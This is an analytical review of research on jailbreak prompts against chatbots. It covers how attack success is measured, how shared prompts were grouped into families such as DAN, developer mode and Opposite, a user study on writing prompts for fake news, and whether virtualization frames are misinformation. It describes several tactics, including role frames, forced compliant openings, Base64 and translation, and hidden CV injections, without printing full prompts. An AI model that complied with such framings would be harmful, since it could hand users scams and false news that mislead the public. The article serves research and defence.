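# Jailbreak community tactics: virtualization, opposite roles, knowledge-cutoff claims and their use to obtain misinformation

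## Refusals, jailbreak prompts and how success is measured

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a language model produce output that its safety training or filters would otherwise stop. Such prompts have circulated online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared over the following year on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets, and found that 1,405 of them were jailbreak prompts. A common tactic is to put the request inside a frame, which may be a fictional world or simulated machine (virtualization), a demand for a second answer from a role that contradicts the first (opposite-role prompting), or a claim that the model's information is out of date (a knowledge-cutoff reference). People can use any of these frames to request a false news story as easily as something dangerous.

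### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to decline some of them. People or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the preferred ones. When a request is for help with a crime, the preferred answer is a refusal. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call anything a model is trained to avoid this way a restricted behavior, and they give creating misinformation as an example. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a separate rule that checks each request against a list.

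Many developers run filters outside the model. These are separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it, and block anything in a prohibited category. Developers also write standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which come before the user's message and describe what the product is for and what the model should decline. The model processes these instructions as ordinary text, like the rest of its input. It is often hard for an outside observer to tell which of these layers produced a given refusal.

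Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version of a request for restricted behavior through the chat window. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. This definition covers the prompts that people trade on forums. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques for security staff, has a wider definition that also includes altering the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

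Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but it is a different problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says it occurs when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted material in one prompt, then trust the output as if a firm boundary separated the two. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, because a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it and can't keep commands and data apart as a database can.

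Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in who is attacking whom. A jailbreaker is a user who wants an answer that the developer has ruled out. In the CV case, the attack deceives the user, a recruiter who has done nothing unusual. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques that an attacker can combine. Shen and colleagues, however, list "prompt injection" among the strategies inside jailbreak prompts, so the phrase does not always refer to hijacked applications.

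### The knowledge cutoff, and two words for false content

After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. When a user asks about a later event, the model can use only the information in its input, which may be search results, if the application supplies them, or just the user's word. A model without search cannot check a claim about last week. The cutoff is also imprecise, because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

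Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Most of the evidence concerns misinformation, because testing a chatbot can show that it wrote something false but not what a person would have done with the text. Chatbots also get facts wrong when nobody is trying to trick them, but those errors are not jailbreaks because there was no refusal to get around.

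### Counting successes

The usual score for a jailbreak prompt is the attack success rate (ASR), and it needs a second number beside it, the baseline success rate:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{unwanted answers with the jailbreak prompt}}{\text{attempts with the jailbreak prompt}}\qquad \text{baseline}=\frac{\text{unwanted answers to plain requests}}{\text{plain requests made}}$$

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends two models the same 100 requests, first plainly and then inside a jailbreak prompt. Model A answers 4 requests without the jailbreak and 40 with it. Model B answers 62 without it and 70 with it. Judged by ASR alone, the prompt looks much more effective against B (70%) than against A (40%). But it raised the share of requests answered by 36 percentage points on A and only 8 on B, which already answered most of them without it.

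Real studies have baselines like B's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues in which models answered between 31% and 52% of supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, and up to 94% in some categories. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy and seven borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in that category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Figures like that one may mislead readers interested in political falsehoods.

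Wei and colleagues had a much better control. They tested 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests without a jailbreak, and GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 none. Nearly all the answers they obtained with jailbreaks were therefore due to the jailbreaks.

The industry consortium MLCommons now routinely reports how often models give unsafe answers both with and without jailbreak attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), first plainly and then under eleven attacks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. They may have detected the attacks or failed to follow the altered prompts, or the scoring may have missed some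 unsafe answers. The results don't show which.

An attack's measured success rate can also depend heavily on how success is defined. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated each request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% when success meant only that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) checked for specific and convincing content. In 31 of 50 answers that they read from one of the models, the model had only translated the request back into English. Another attack, which set the request in a science-fiction story, scored zero under a trained classifier and 37.3% under the judge model. False claims are even harder to score, because someone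 must decide whether a falsehood spoken by a fictional character counts.

Judges also make plain mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the rate one should expect to measure is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one model and undercounts them on the other. When Maple and colleagues checked the judge in the MLCommons benchmark against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers. If it had made this mistake as often in the main run, every measured rate in the benchmark would be at least 37.9%. The overall rates are far lower, so the judge must have made it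 less often there. Small differences between the benchmark's scores still deserve little trust.

Then there is the number of tries. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works, which makes the ASR a share of requests and no longer a share of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent attempts works is

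$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition without any jailbreak. They put the 160 requests from the Chu evaluation to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with a published 88% for the best jailbreak on the same model. The two results used different judges, and the set includes some harmless requests, but the comparison suggests that elaborate jailbreaks add little to simple repetition. Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests a hundred times on a version of the same model and got a success rate of 100% by the refusal-phrase test and 50% by the judge model. They suspect that training has made the unsafe answer rare without removing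 it, which they call "probabilistic suppression".

### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues asked why jailbreaks worked on models trained to refuse. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and proposed two explanations.

They called the first competing objectives. Training rewards a model for predicting text well, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can set these goals against one another. One of their tests told the model to begin its answer with a willing-sounding phrase. Training penalizes refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model complies. Text that opens this way rarely turns into a refusal, so the model is most likely to continue with an answer. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests. When they replaced the phrase with a bare greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which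 suggests that the wording of the opening caused the higher rate.

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model picks up a wide range of abilities from its general training, while safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore handle some forms of input that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, a scheme that computers use to write data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in this form and answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. On this view, a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak, since safety training has to cover each new ability. Wei and colleagues also did not expect scale to fix competing objectives, because the training formula behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, includes terms that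 keep the model close to the original text-predicting version.

Because GPT-4 and Claude were closed systems, the researchers could show only that prompts built on the two ideas worked, which they called indirect confirmation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as insufficiently understood.

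Researchers have since used open models to study how jailbreaks work internally. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies one signal that marks a request as harmful, mainly at the end of the user's instruction, and another associated with refusing, just after it. Certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) attributes one type of jailbreak to competition between components that continue the text and components that push toward refusal. These results fit the competing-objectives explanation fairly well, because a model that still registers the harm is unlikely to have complied through failing to recognize the request. However, the finding covers only some jailbreaks, and the detailed work in *HARC* used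 models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

The evidence on mismatched generalization is more mixed. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a safe example generalized to new tasks much less well than models trained on an unsafe one, even though both learned their training tasks about equally well. It tested drone navigation and an office assistant, which are quite different from chat refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says safeguards can fail in uncommon languages, but the score for this translation attack fell from 96.0% to 2.7% when Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge. Their models were small and may have translated badly, so the result casts doubt on high scores for translation attacks but doesn't refute the idea behind them.

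Competing objectives seems the more useful explanation for requests inside a role or a story. Such frames usually leave the request in plain language, which safety training covers best, and add instructions for the model to follow. In the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Encodings and other changes to the surface of the text drew unsafe answers 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests, although some models may have failed to decode them. Safety training can also cover role-play frames. One of the top-rated role-play prompts of spring 2023 worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests and on Claude v1.3 for none, and Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. Claude also refused harmless requests inside the role play.

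## How shared jailbreak prompts were sorted into families

People copy and alter each other's jailbreak prompts, so the 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected contain far fewer than 1,405 ideas. To find groups of related prompts, they used a computer to compare the wording of every prompt with that of every other. They call each group a "community", but "prompt family" is clearer because the groups are made up of prompts, not people. Virtualization and Opposite are two of the eleven families they describe in detail, while knowledge-cutoff references have no family of their own.

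### Where the prompts came from

The prompts came from fourteen sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on Discord (a chat platform where people join groups by invitation), three prompt websites and two existing datasets. Shen and colleagues mostly let users decide what counted as a jailbreak. On Reddit and Discord, they took posts with tags such as "jailbreak" or "bypass", and everything in a forum devoted to jailbreaking. On FlowGPT, a website where people post prompts for others to use, they took every prompt with the jailbreak tag. The websites supplied 509 of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, 405 of them from FlowGPT. Discord supplied 469, Reddit 425 and the datasets 2.

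To check the users' tags, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 ordinary prompts and 200 jailbreak prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that people can tell the two kinds apart, but not how often the tags were right. The method would also miss jailbreaks posted without a tag or in an unusual format.

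Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts posted nine each on average and kept posting for more than 100 days. Together, those 28 accounts posted roughly 250 prompts, or about a sixth of the collection.

### Grouping by wording

The sorting starts from the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Turning "Shut the door." into "Shut the book." takes two replacements, *d* with *b* and *r* with *k*, so the distance is 2. Turning "Shut the door." into "Close the door." takes four replacements and one insertion, so the distance is 5.

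Longer texts have more room to differ, so researchers usually convert the distance $d$ into a similarity between 0 and 1. A common formula divides by the length of the longer text:

$$s(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Edit distance measures spelling rather than meaning. "Shut the door." and "Shut the book." have 14 characters each and differ in two, which gives a similarity of $1-2/14\approx0.86$. "Close the door." has 15 characters and is five edits away from "Shut the door.", so their similarity is only $1-5/15\approx0.67$, even though they mean the same thing.

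Shen and colleagues linked two prompts whenever their similarity exceeded 0.5. Of the 986,310 possible pairs among the 1,405 prompts, only about 4,500 (0.457%) passed this threshold. They then applied the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in a network. It starts with each prompt in its own group and moves prompts into neighbouring groups as long as each move raises a score called modularity. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process until no move raises the score. This produced 131 groups.

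Modularity compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if the same prompts had their links placed at random:

$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{L}-\left(\frac{D_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the total weight of all links, $L_c$ is the weight of the links inside group $c$, and $D_c$ is the summed weight of the links at each prompt in the group, so a link between two members counts twice. The sorting scored 0.851. A network made of $k$ equal and completely separate pieces scores $1-1/k$, so ten such pieces score 0.9. A score as high as 0.851 is unsurprising when fewer than one pair of prompts in two hundred has a link, and it is little evidence that the groups are meaningful.

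The choice of algorithm made little difference. Three alternatives produced between 127 and 140 groups, with slightly lower modularity. The similarity threshold probably matters more, since a stricter one would split families and a looser one would merge them. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after inspecting the distribution of similarity scores.

The researchers read the prompts in each group and chose its name themselves. They represented each family by its most central prompt, the one closest overall to the rest. A single prompt represents some families much better than others. In the first version of the paper, from August 2023, the average closeness was 0.975 for Virtualization and 0.590 for Guidelines, so the Virtualization prompts were nearly copies of one another.

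### The eleven largest families

The August 2023 version covers 666 jailbreak prompts and describes eight families. The final version, with data to December 2023, describes eleven. The table combines mean lengths from the final version with counts and dates from the first.

| Family | What its prompts do | Mean length in tokens (final version) | Prompts (first version) | Dates in 2023 (first version) |
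|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Claim that the model has a privileged "developer mode", and combine several tactics | 934 | 35 | 8 Feb to 7 May |
| Toxic | Demand profanity as well as an answer | 514 | 23 | 11 Mar to 22 Apr |
| Basic | Cast the model as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character without rules | 426 | 43 | 8 Jan to 7 May |
| Start Prompt | Use a distinctive opening text to set how the model should behave | 1,122 | 32 | 10 Feb to 7 May |
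| Exception | Declare the conversation exempt from the usual ethical rules | 588 | not listed | not listed |
| Anarchy | Cast the model as an amoral character who never refuses | 328 | 18 | 3 to 27 Apr |
| Narrative | Ask for answers in the form of a narrative | 1,050 | not listed | not listed |
| Opposite | Set up two roles, the second always opposing the first | 454 | 19 | 8 Jan to 13 Apr |
| Guidelines | Tell the model to drop its developer's instructions and follow new ones | 496 | 17 | 16 Feb to 13 Apr |
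| Fictional | Build the request around invented characters or settings | 647 | not listed | not listed |
| Virtualization | Set up a fictional world or virtual machine and put the instructions inside it | 850 | 9 | 28 Feb to 7 May |

These families cover only part of what people shared. The eight in the first version contained 196 of its 666 prompts, or 29%, and the rest were in smaller groups. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the eleven families on GPT-3.5 and found that they worked almost as well as those inside, with an average success rate of 64.4% compared with 68.5%.

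The counts also seem to measure postings more than distinct prompts. The total of 1,405 is exactly the sum of the counts for the fourteen sources, so a prompt copied from Reddit to Discord probably counts once in each place.

The Virtualization family most likely gained no members between the first version and the final one, which has seven more months of data, so everything known about it most likely comes from the same nine texts. In both versions, its prompts span 68 days, end on 7 May 2023 and have a mean length of 850 tokens. The end date in the first version means little by itself, because data collection stopped that week and three other families end on the same day. The mean length of Opposite rose from 443 to 454 tokens, so its membership must have changed.

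People probably kept using the idea of simulated worlds after May 2023, even though the wording of one prompt died out. They may have reworded the prompt so heavily that later versions no longer met the threshold, or taken it somewhere outside the fourteen sources. Exception, Narrative and Fictional, the three families that appear only in the final version, all seem to rely on role play or storytelling.

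### Wording and tactics don't line up

The sorting groups prompts by shared text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to group them by tactic. For example, the most central prompt of the Advanced family contains a knowledge-cutoff reference, a virtual machine and a demand for two answers. It therefore uses all three tactics discussed here, but it belongs to neither the Virtualization family nor the Opposite family.

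The most central Start Prompt text also asks for two answers, one standard and one unrestricted. In the first version, Advanced and Start Prompt together had 67 prompts, while Opposite had 19. Advanced and Start Prompt prompts each had very uniform wording, so most of the 67 probably use the two-answer format. If so, most two-answer prompts were outside Opposite, the family whose name matches the format.

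The keywords also suggest that opposite roles appear outside the Opposite family. Shen and colleagues computed them automatically, as words common in one family and rare in the others. "Evil twin" is a keyword of Fictional and not of Opposite, although an evil twin is a clear example of a contradicting role. A few prompts may be enough to make a phrase a keyword, so this doesn't make Fictional a second Opposite family, but searching the Opposite family alone would miss some prompts that use the tactic.

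Differences in length can also separate related prompts. Suppose one prompt has 400 characters and another contains all of it plus 600 more. Turning the short one into the long one takes at least 600 insertions, so by the formula above their similarity cannot exceed 0.4 and they get no direct link. They could still join the same family through a prompt of intermediate length. But a long scenario built around a short two-role prompt has a good chance of landing in a different family from the original.

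Sorting the prompts by meaning might not have worked better. Shen and colleagues also mapped the prompts by meaning, and many jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary ones. They read the ordinary prompts and found that these often asked ChatGPT to play a character too.

The families do capture copying. If someone changes only the character's name in a DAN prompt, the edit distance is small and the copy stays in the family. This seems right, because an experiment in *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that giving the model's character an ordinary name made little difference to how well a prompt worked. A family is therefore a reasonable record of one text and its edited copies, but its size is a poor guide to how often people used a tactic.

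### Two classifications made by hand

Another method is to read every prompt and label what it does. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, did this with 78 prompts collected from the website JailbreakChat up to April 2023. Three of them labelled the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, and revised the list until they agreed on ten. They grouped these patterns into three types. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the question. Attention shifting changes both the setting and the task, for example from answering a question to continuing or translating a text. In privilege escalation, the user claims to lift the restrictions outright.

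A prompt can have several patterns in this scheme, which fits the material better than putting each prompt in a single group. But 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%) involve pretending, so that type does little to distinguish them. The ten patterns are also unevenly represented. The number of test runs reported for each implies that about 70 prompts use character role play and only one uses translation. Virtualization would fall under pretending, with no label to separate it from an ordinary persona.

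Yu and colleagues studied a larger set of 448 prompts from Reddit, Discord, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat and other sites. They removed duplicates but kept altered versions, and left out prompts that forum users had voted down. Three researchers drew up ten patterns in five categories. Two coders then applied them with a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.873. The largest category, with 218 prompts, was virtual AI simulation, in which the model plays a different AI system or a changed version of itself. Role play had 141 prompts, structured response (such as answering in code) had 42, and disguised intent (claiming a harmless purpose) had 10. The remaining 37 were hybrids.

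These ten patterns come closer to the tactics than those of Liu and colleagues:

| Tactic | Shen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualization | The Virtualization family, and part of Advanced | No separate pattern; falls under pretending | "Imagined Scenario", a kind of role play |
| Opposite-role prompting | The Opposite family, and parts of Advanced, Start Prompt and probably Fictional | No separate pattern | "Opposite Mode", a kind of virtual AI simulation |
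| Knowledge-cutoff reference | A strategy within Advanced, under the heading of deception | No separate pattern | No separate pattern |

The families match the tactics only loosely. "Opposite Mode" covers prompts that ask the model to behave in the opposite way to normal, but they don't necessarily ask for two answers side by side. "Imagined Scenario" includes a dialogue between film characters planning a crime, which is a story but not really a simulated machine.

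No scheme has a separate group for knowledge-cutoff references, probably because a claim about the model's training date usually supports some other request, such as a demand to simulate a mode that supposedly appeared later. Coders who label a prompt by its main idea will ignore a supporting sentence. Labeling by main idea may also explain why Yu and colleagues classed only 8% of their prompts as hybrids, while Shen and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often combine techniques. None of the three studies reports how many prompts mention the knowledge cutoff.

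The three studies' sources overlap. Shen and colleagues also collected prompts from JailbreakChat, the only source Liu and colleagues used, and Yu and colleagues drew on many of the same sites. All three found that role play and invented personas dominate, but they were largely describing the same prompts, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to three. The finding is still sound for the sites they covered in 2023.

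### Copying and reinventing

Collections of posted jailbreak prompts don't show how people came to write them. Yu and colleagues studied the writing directly in an experiment with 92 people, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Each participant's task was to get GPT-3.5 to produce misinformation by responding in as much detail as possible to a request for a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop when they wished. The researchers explained what a jailbreak prompt was but showed no examples, to avoid steering participants toward known approaches.

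Half the participants counted as novices because they had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a ten-point scale. The other half were self-described experts. In each half, 23 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts and 23 had to work alone. Human annotators scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

Of the 46 novices, 39 simply asked for the fake story, as did 11 of the 46 experts, and every one of these requests failed. The baseline success rate in this experiment was therefore close to zero, so the later successes were real jailbreaks. Twenty-one of the novices then made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those attempts failed too.

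Forty-one of the experts (89%, although the paper gives 95.3%) imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often reusing the same excuses or names for the simulated AI. More experts than novices obtained detailed answers, and some novices received only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116), though with 46 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

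Many novices arrived at familiar strategies, such as role play or a disguised purpose, but their wording varied more than the experts'. Some also found a variant that Yu and colleagues had not seen in their 448 prompts, in which the user claims to need the fake story to protect someone. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Some novices may have seen jailbreak prompts before, since a self-rating of 4 or 5 implies some knowledge, but the pattern still suggests that the basic ideas are easy to come up with.

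If that is right, grouping prompts by edit distance captures only one of the two ways a tactic spreads. It would group the experts' near-copies but scatter the novices' versions, which share an idea but hardly any text. The experiment was narrow because its participants came from social media and word of mouth, nearly two thirds were aged 18 to 25, and they all worked on one request and one model. It also didn't measure how many people outside a study would make the effort.

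### How prompts moved between platforms

In the first version of their paper, Shen and colleagues traced when each family appeared on each platform. Prompts generally started on Reddit and spread from there. The earliest Basic prompt appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, and about a month later variants began to appear in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Prompts appeared last on the prompt websites, with an average lag of about 20 days.

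The prompts from January 2023 were also the most varied, covering a wider area on the map of meanings than those from later months. Shen and colleagues think people experimented at first and then settled on what worked. In late April the prompts shifted again, toward the wording of the Advanced family.

The Toxic, Opposite and Anarchy families spread differently from most, circulating mainly on Discord. In the first version of the paper, Anarchy appeared only there. The people posting it asked others not to share it on public sites, where it might attract attention. Shen and colleagues concluded from this that jailbreak sharing was moving from public platforms to private ones, which would make new prompts harder for developers to find.

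Their conclusion had changed by the final version. Reddit and Discord still accounted for at least 62% of the jailbreak prompts in each month up to August 2023, but from September onward more than three quarters came from websites. The paper now describes a move toward sites built for collecting prompts. Such sites are open to anyone, so the new conclusion is nearly the reverse of the earlier warning.

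The later finding depends heavily on one website, FlowGPT. JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, and the prompts from the third site, a browser extension called AIPRM, end in June, so every website prompt from the autumn came from FlowGPT. FlowGPT's growth was real, and Shen and colleagues raised the matter with its security team. But because the study used a fixed list of fourteen sources, people who moved to a new Discord server or forum would appear only as a decline on Reddit and Discord. Such a study is also most likely to miss private sharing. The data end in December 2023, four months into the change, too soon to tell whether it lasted.

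## Virtualization: placing the request inside a simulated world

Virtualization puts a request inside a fictional world, which Shen and colleagues compare to a virtual machine. The prompts in their Virtualization family put all their other tactics inside that world. The family's most distinctive words include "world" and "DAN", the character from the Basic family, so these prompts seem to place a persona that people were already using on its own in an invented setting.

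### Where the word comes from

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A program running on it behaves as if it had its own processor and memory, while a real computer, the host, carries out the computation. Security staff often open suspicious files on a virtual machine because a program inside it normally can't affect the host.

Attackers also use virtual machines. *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites an iPhone attack that hid a small virtual machine inside an image file. The phone's image-decoding code did not check memory use, so the virtual machine could reach the phone's own memory. Kang, Li and colleagues note that it could have done no harm without some way of interacting with the host.

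In February 2023, researchers applied the idea of virtualization to OpenAI's models. They had noticed that a model trained to follow instructions can do some of what a program does, such as storing a value under a name, carrying out steps in order and choosing between branches. They reasoned that it could also "emulate" a fictitious scenario, as a host emulates a machine. Their example was a novel about a persuasive salesman, ending with an email he supposedly writes that would work as a real scam. Setting up the scenario took several messages, a process they compared to booting a computer.

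The comparison fits the setup well. A model predicts each reply from the whole conversation, so a world described at the start keeps shaping the answers without further reminders. Simulating a machine is also an ordinary use of a chatbot. One of the datasets Shen and colleagues collected has 166 prompts that cast ChatGPT in roles such as translator, storyteller or Linux terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), and only two of them were jailbreak prompts.

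Unlike a real virtual machine, a chatbot's fictional world is not isolated. The host's software enforces a boundary around a virtual machine, and an attacker needs a flaw, like the missing memory check on the iPhone, to cross it. With a chatbot, the same model writes the text inside and outside the story, and all of it appears on the user's screen. The salesman's email works just as well when the user copies it out of the novel and sends it.

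The model doesn't run anything either. A simulated terminal may list files that don't exist, because the model is only predicting what a file list would look like. The victims also differ, since the iPhone attack harmed the phone and a scam email harms the person who receives it. Shen and colleagues take the comparison too literally when they write of harm to "the underlying LLMs".

Kang and colleagues also suggest that filters on users' messages are limited for the same reason that no general method can predict what every possible program will do without running it, a result related to the halting problem. The proof doesn't apply to chatbots, since a reply has a maximum length and a developer can always generate it, check it and withhold it. A filter also doesn't have to be right about every message to be useful. They are still right that these filters are limited in practice, because the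 opening of a story may give little sign of what the user will ask for later. This is a reason to check the reply as well as the request.

### Personas, stories and hypothetical questions

People often confuse virtualization with other frames that involve pretending. The differences are easier to see with a harmless example, the popular but false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The wall is generally less than ten metres wide, which is more than ten thousand times too narrow for the eye to resolve from 384,000 km away.

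| Frame | What the user sets up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A speaker | An overconfident tour guide explains what astronauts can see |
| Ordinary story | Characters and events | A grandfather tells his granddaughter that astronauts saw the wall from the Moon, and she looks it up |
| Hypothetical question | A supposition on which the answer depends | How wide would the wall have to be for someone on the Moon to see it? |
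| Virtualization | A world whose facts or rules stay in force for later requests | In a world where the wall is visible from the Moon, the user asks for a newspaper report |

The answer to the hypothetical question is roughly 110 km, and it is true in the real world. A good answer to a hypothetical question keeps the "if" in view. The newspaper report drops it. Let $p$ be the claim that the wall is visible from the Moon, and let $F(p)$ mean that $p$ is true in the fiction. $F(p)$ can be true while $p$ is false:

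$$F(p)\not\Rightarrow p$$

The user's opening message establishes $F(p)$, but the report simply states $p$.

The frames overlap. A persona can be placed in a simulated world, as DAN apparently is in the Virtualization family. Shen and colleagues' Narrative family includes the keywords "rpg" (role-playing game) and "player". In such a game, the world and its rules persist from turn to turn, so it is closer to virtualization than to a short story. For false claims, it matters most whether the user gets back a story or a document that supposedly comes from inside one.

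### An early test

Kang and colleagues tested virtualization on 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. They counted an attempt as successful if it triggered neither OpenAI's input filter nor its output filter and the reply was not a refusal or otherwise useless.

All 25 scenarios succeeded with virtualization, but 13 of them also succeeded as plain requests, including every scam and every product promotion. Virtualization changed the outcome in the other 12, including all five conspiracy theories, the category closest to misinformation.

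The 100% score is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers used one template for all the conspiracy theories and wrote the prompts themselves, taking up to nine attempts for each, so the score applies to prompts that could be adjusted until they worked. Misspelling sensitive words also succeeded in every scenario, which suggests that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak in general rather than especially vulnerable to fiction. OpenAI later blocked many of the exact prompts, but modified versions still worked.

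The test also can't show why the model complied. One plausible explanation is competing objectives, since refusing mid-story neither follows the user's instructions nor continues the text naturally. Mismatched generalization may also contribute, if safety training contained few requests set inside long fictions. A success required getting past the model and both filters, so the results don't distinguish between a model that refuses too little and a filter that missed the request.

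A fictional setting can also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, because the model may apply the invented world's rules to the request. In one example from Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fully answered a plain request for a series of campaign emails but declined the same request inside a prompt from the Exception family, because the character it was playing had a different purpose. Jailbreak prompts did worse than plain requests in some of their tests on political lobbying, and they attribute this mainly to poor prompt design.

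Later measurements of fictional frames depend heavily on how responses are scored, as Nguyen and colleagues' test of a science-fiction attack showed. Part of the difficulty may be deciding how to judge a false or harmful statement inside a story.

### Whether a false claim in fiction is misinformation

Virtualization relies on the argument, stated or implied, that a false claim inside a fiction is not misinformation, so a model has no reason to refuse to write it. The argument's premises are that models should be able to write fiction and that an author does not assert what a character says.

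Few people would dispute that models should write fiction, including lines for liars, cranks and propagandists. But some users ask for a story only to get text that the model would otherwise refuse to write. The salesman's email would cheat people with or without a novel around it. A novelist also rarely needs the complete email, since a line or two and the victim's reaction are usually enough.

The claim about assertion is mostly right. Nobody thinks a writer who invents the grandfather is vouching for what he says about astronomy. The claim is weaker for facts that a narrator gives as background. Readers of a novel set in present-day Beijing will probably assume that its geography is accurate, and they could easily pick up a false belief about the wall from a passing remark. Still, a writer who openly presents a book as a novel hasn't lied to anyone.

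However, the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. A text can be misinformation even if its author asserts nothing, because misinformation depends on what the text leads readers to believe, not on anyone's intent. A novel usually doesn't mislead its readers, because they know it is fiction. But if someone copies part of the text and posts it elsewhere, people can believe claims that the author never asserted.

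If a user copies out the grandfather's remark, readers can still see that a character is talking, and in the full story the granddaughter later finds out that he is wrong. The newspaper report from the invented world, however, has a headline, a date and a quotation from an astronaut, and it concerns a real wall and the real Moon. Only the conversation that produced it showed that it was fiction. The user can post the report on social media without changing a word, and someone who comes across it there sees a plain statement of $p$.

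Free-standing form alone isn't enough to justify refusing to write a false news report. People can take any text out of context, and hardly anyone wants to ban satirical websites, which publish free-standing false news every day. But readers can usually recognize satire by its absurdity or the name of the site, and a user who asks for a report that is realistic in every detail is asking the model to leave those signals out.

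The defender could also say, correctly, that the person who spreads the report is responsible for the deception, but a developer may still have good reason not to supply the text. The strength of that reason depends on what would happen if people believed the report. A false report about the Great Wall would do almost no damage, so a model may as well write it. A false report that a particular bank has run out of money could cause a panic, and the damage would be the same even if the report was first written as part of a story.

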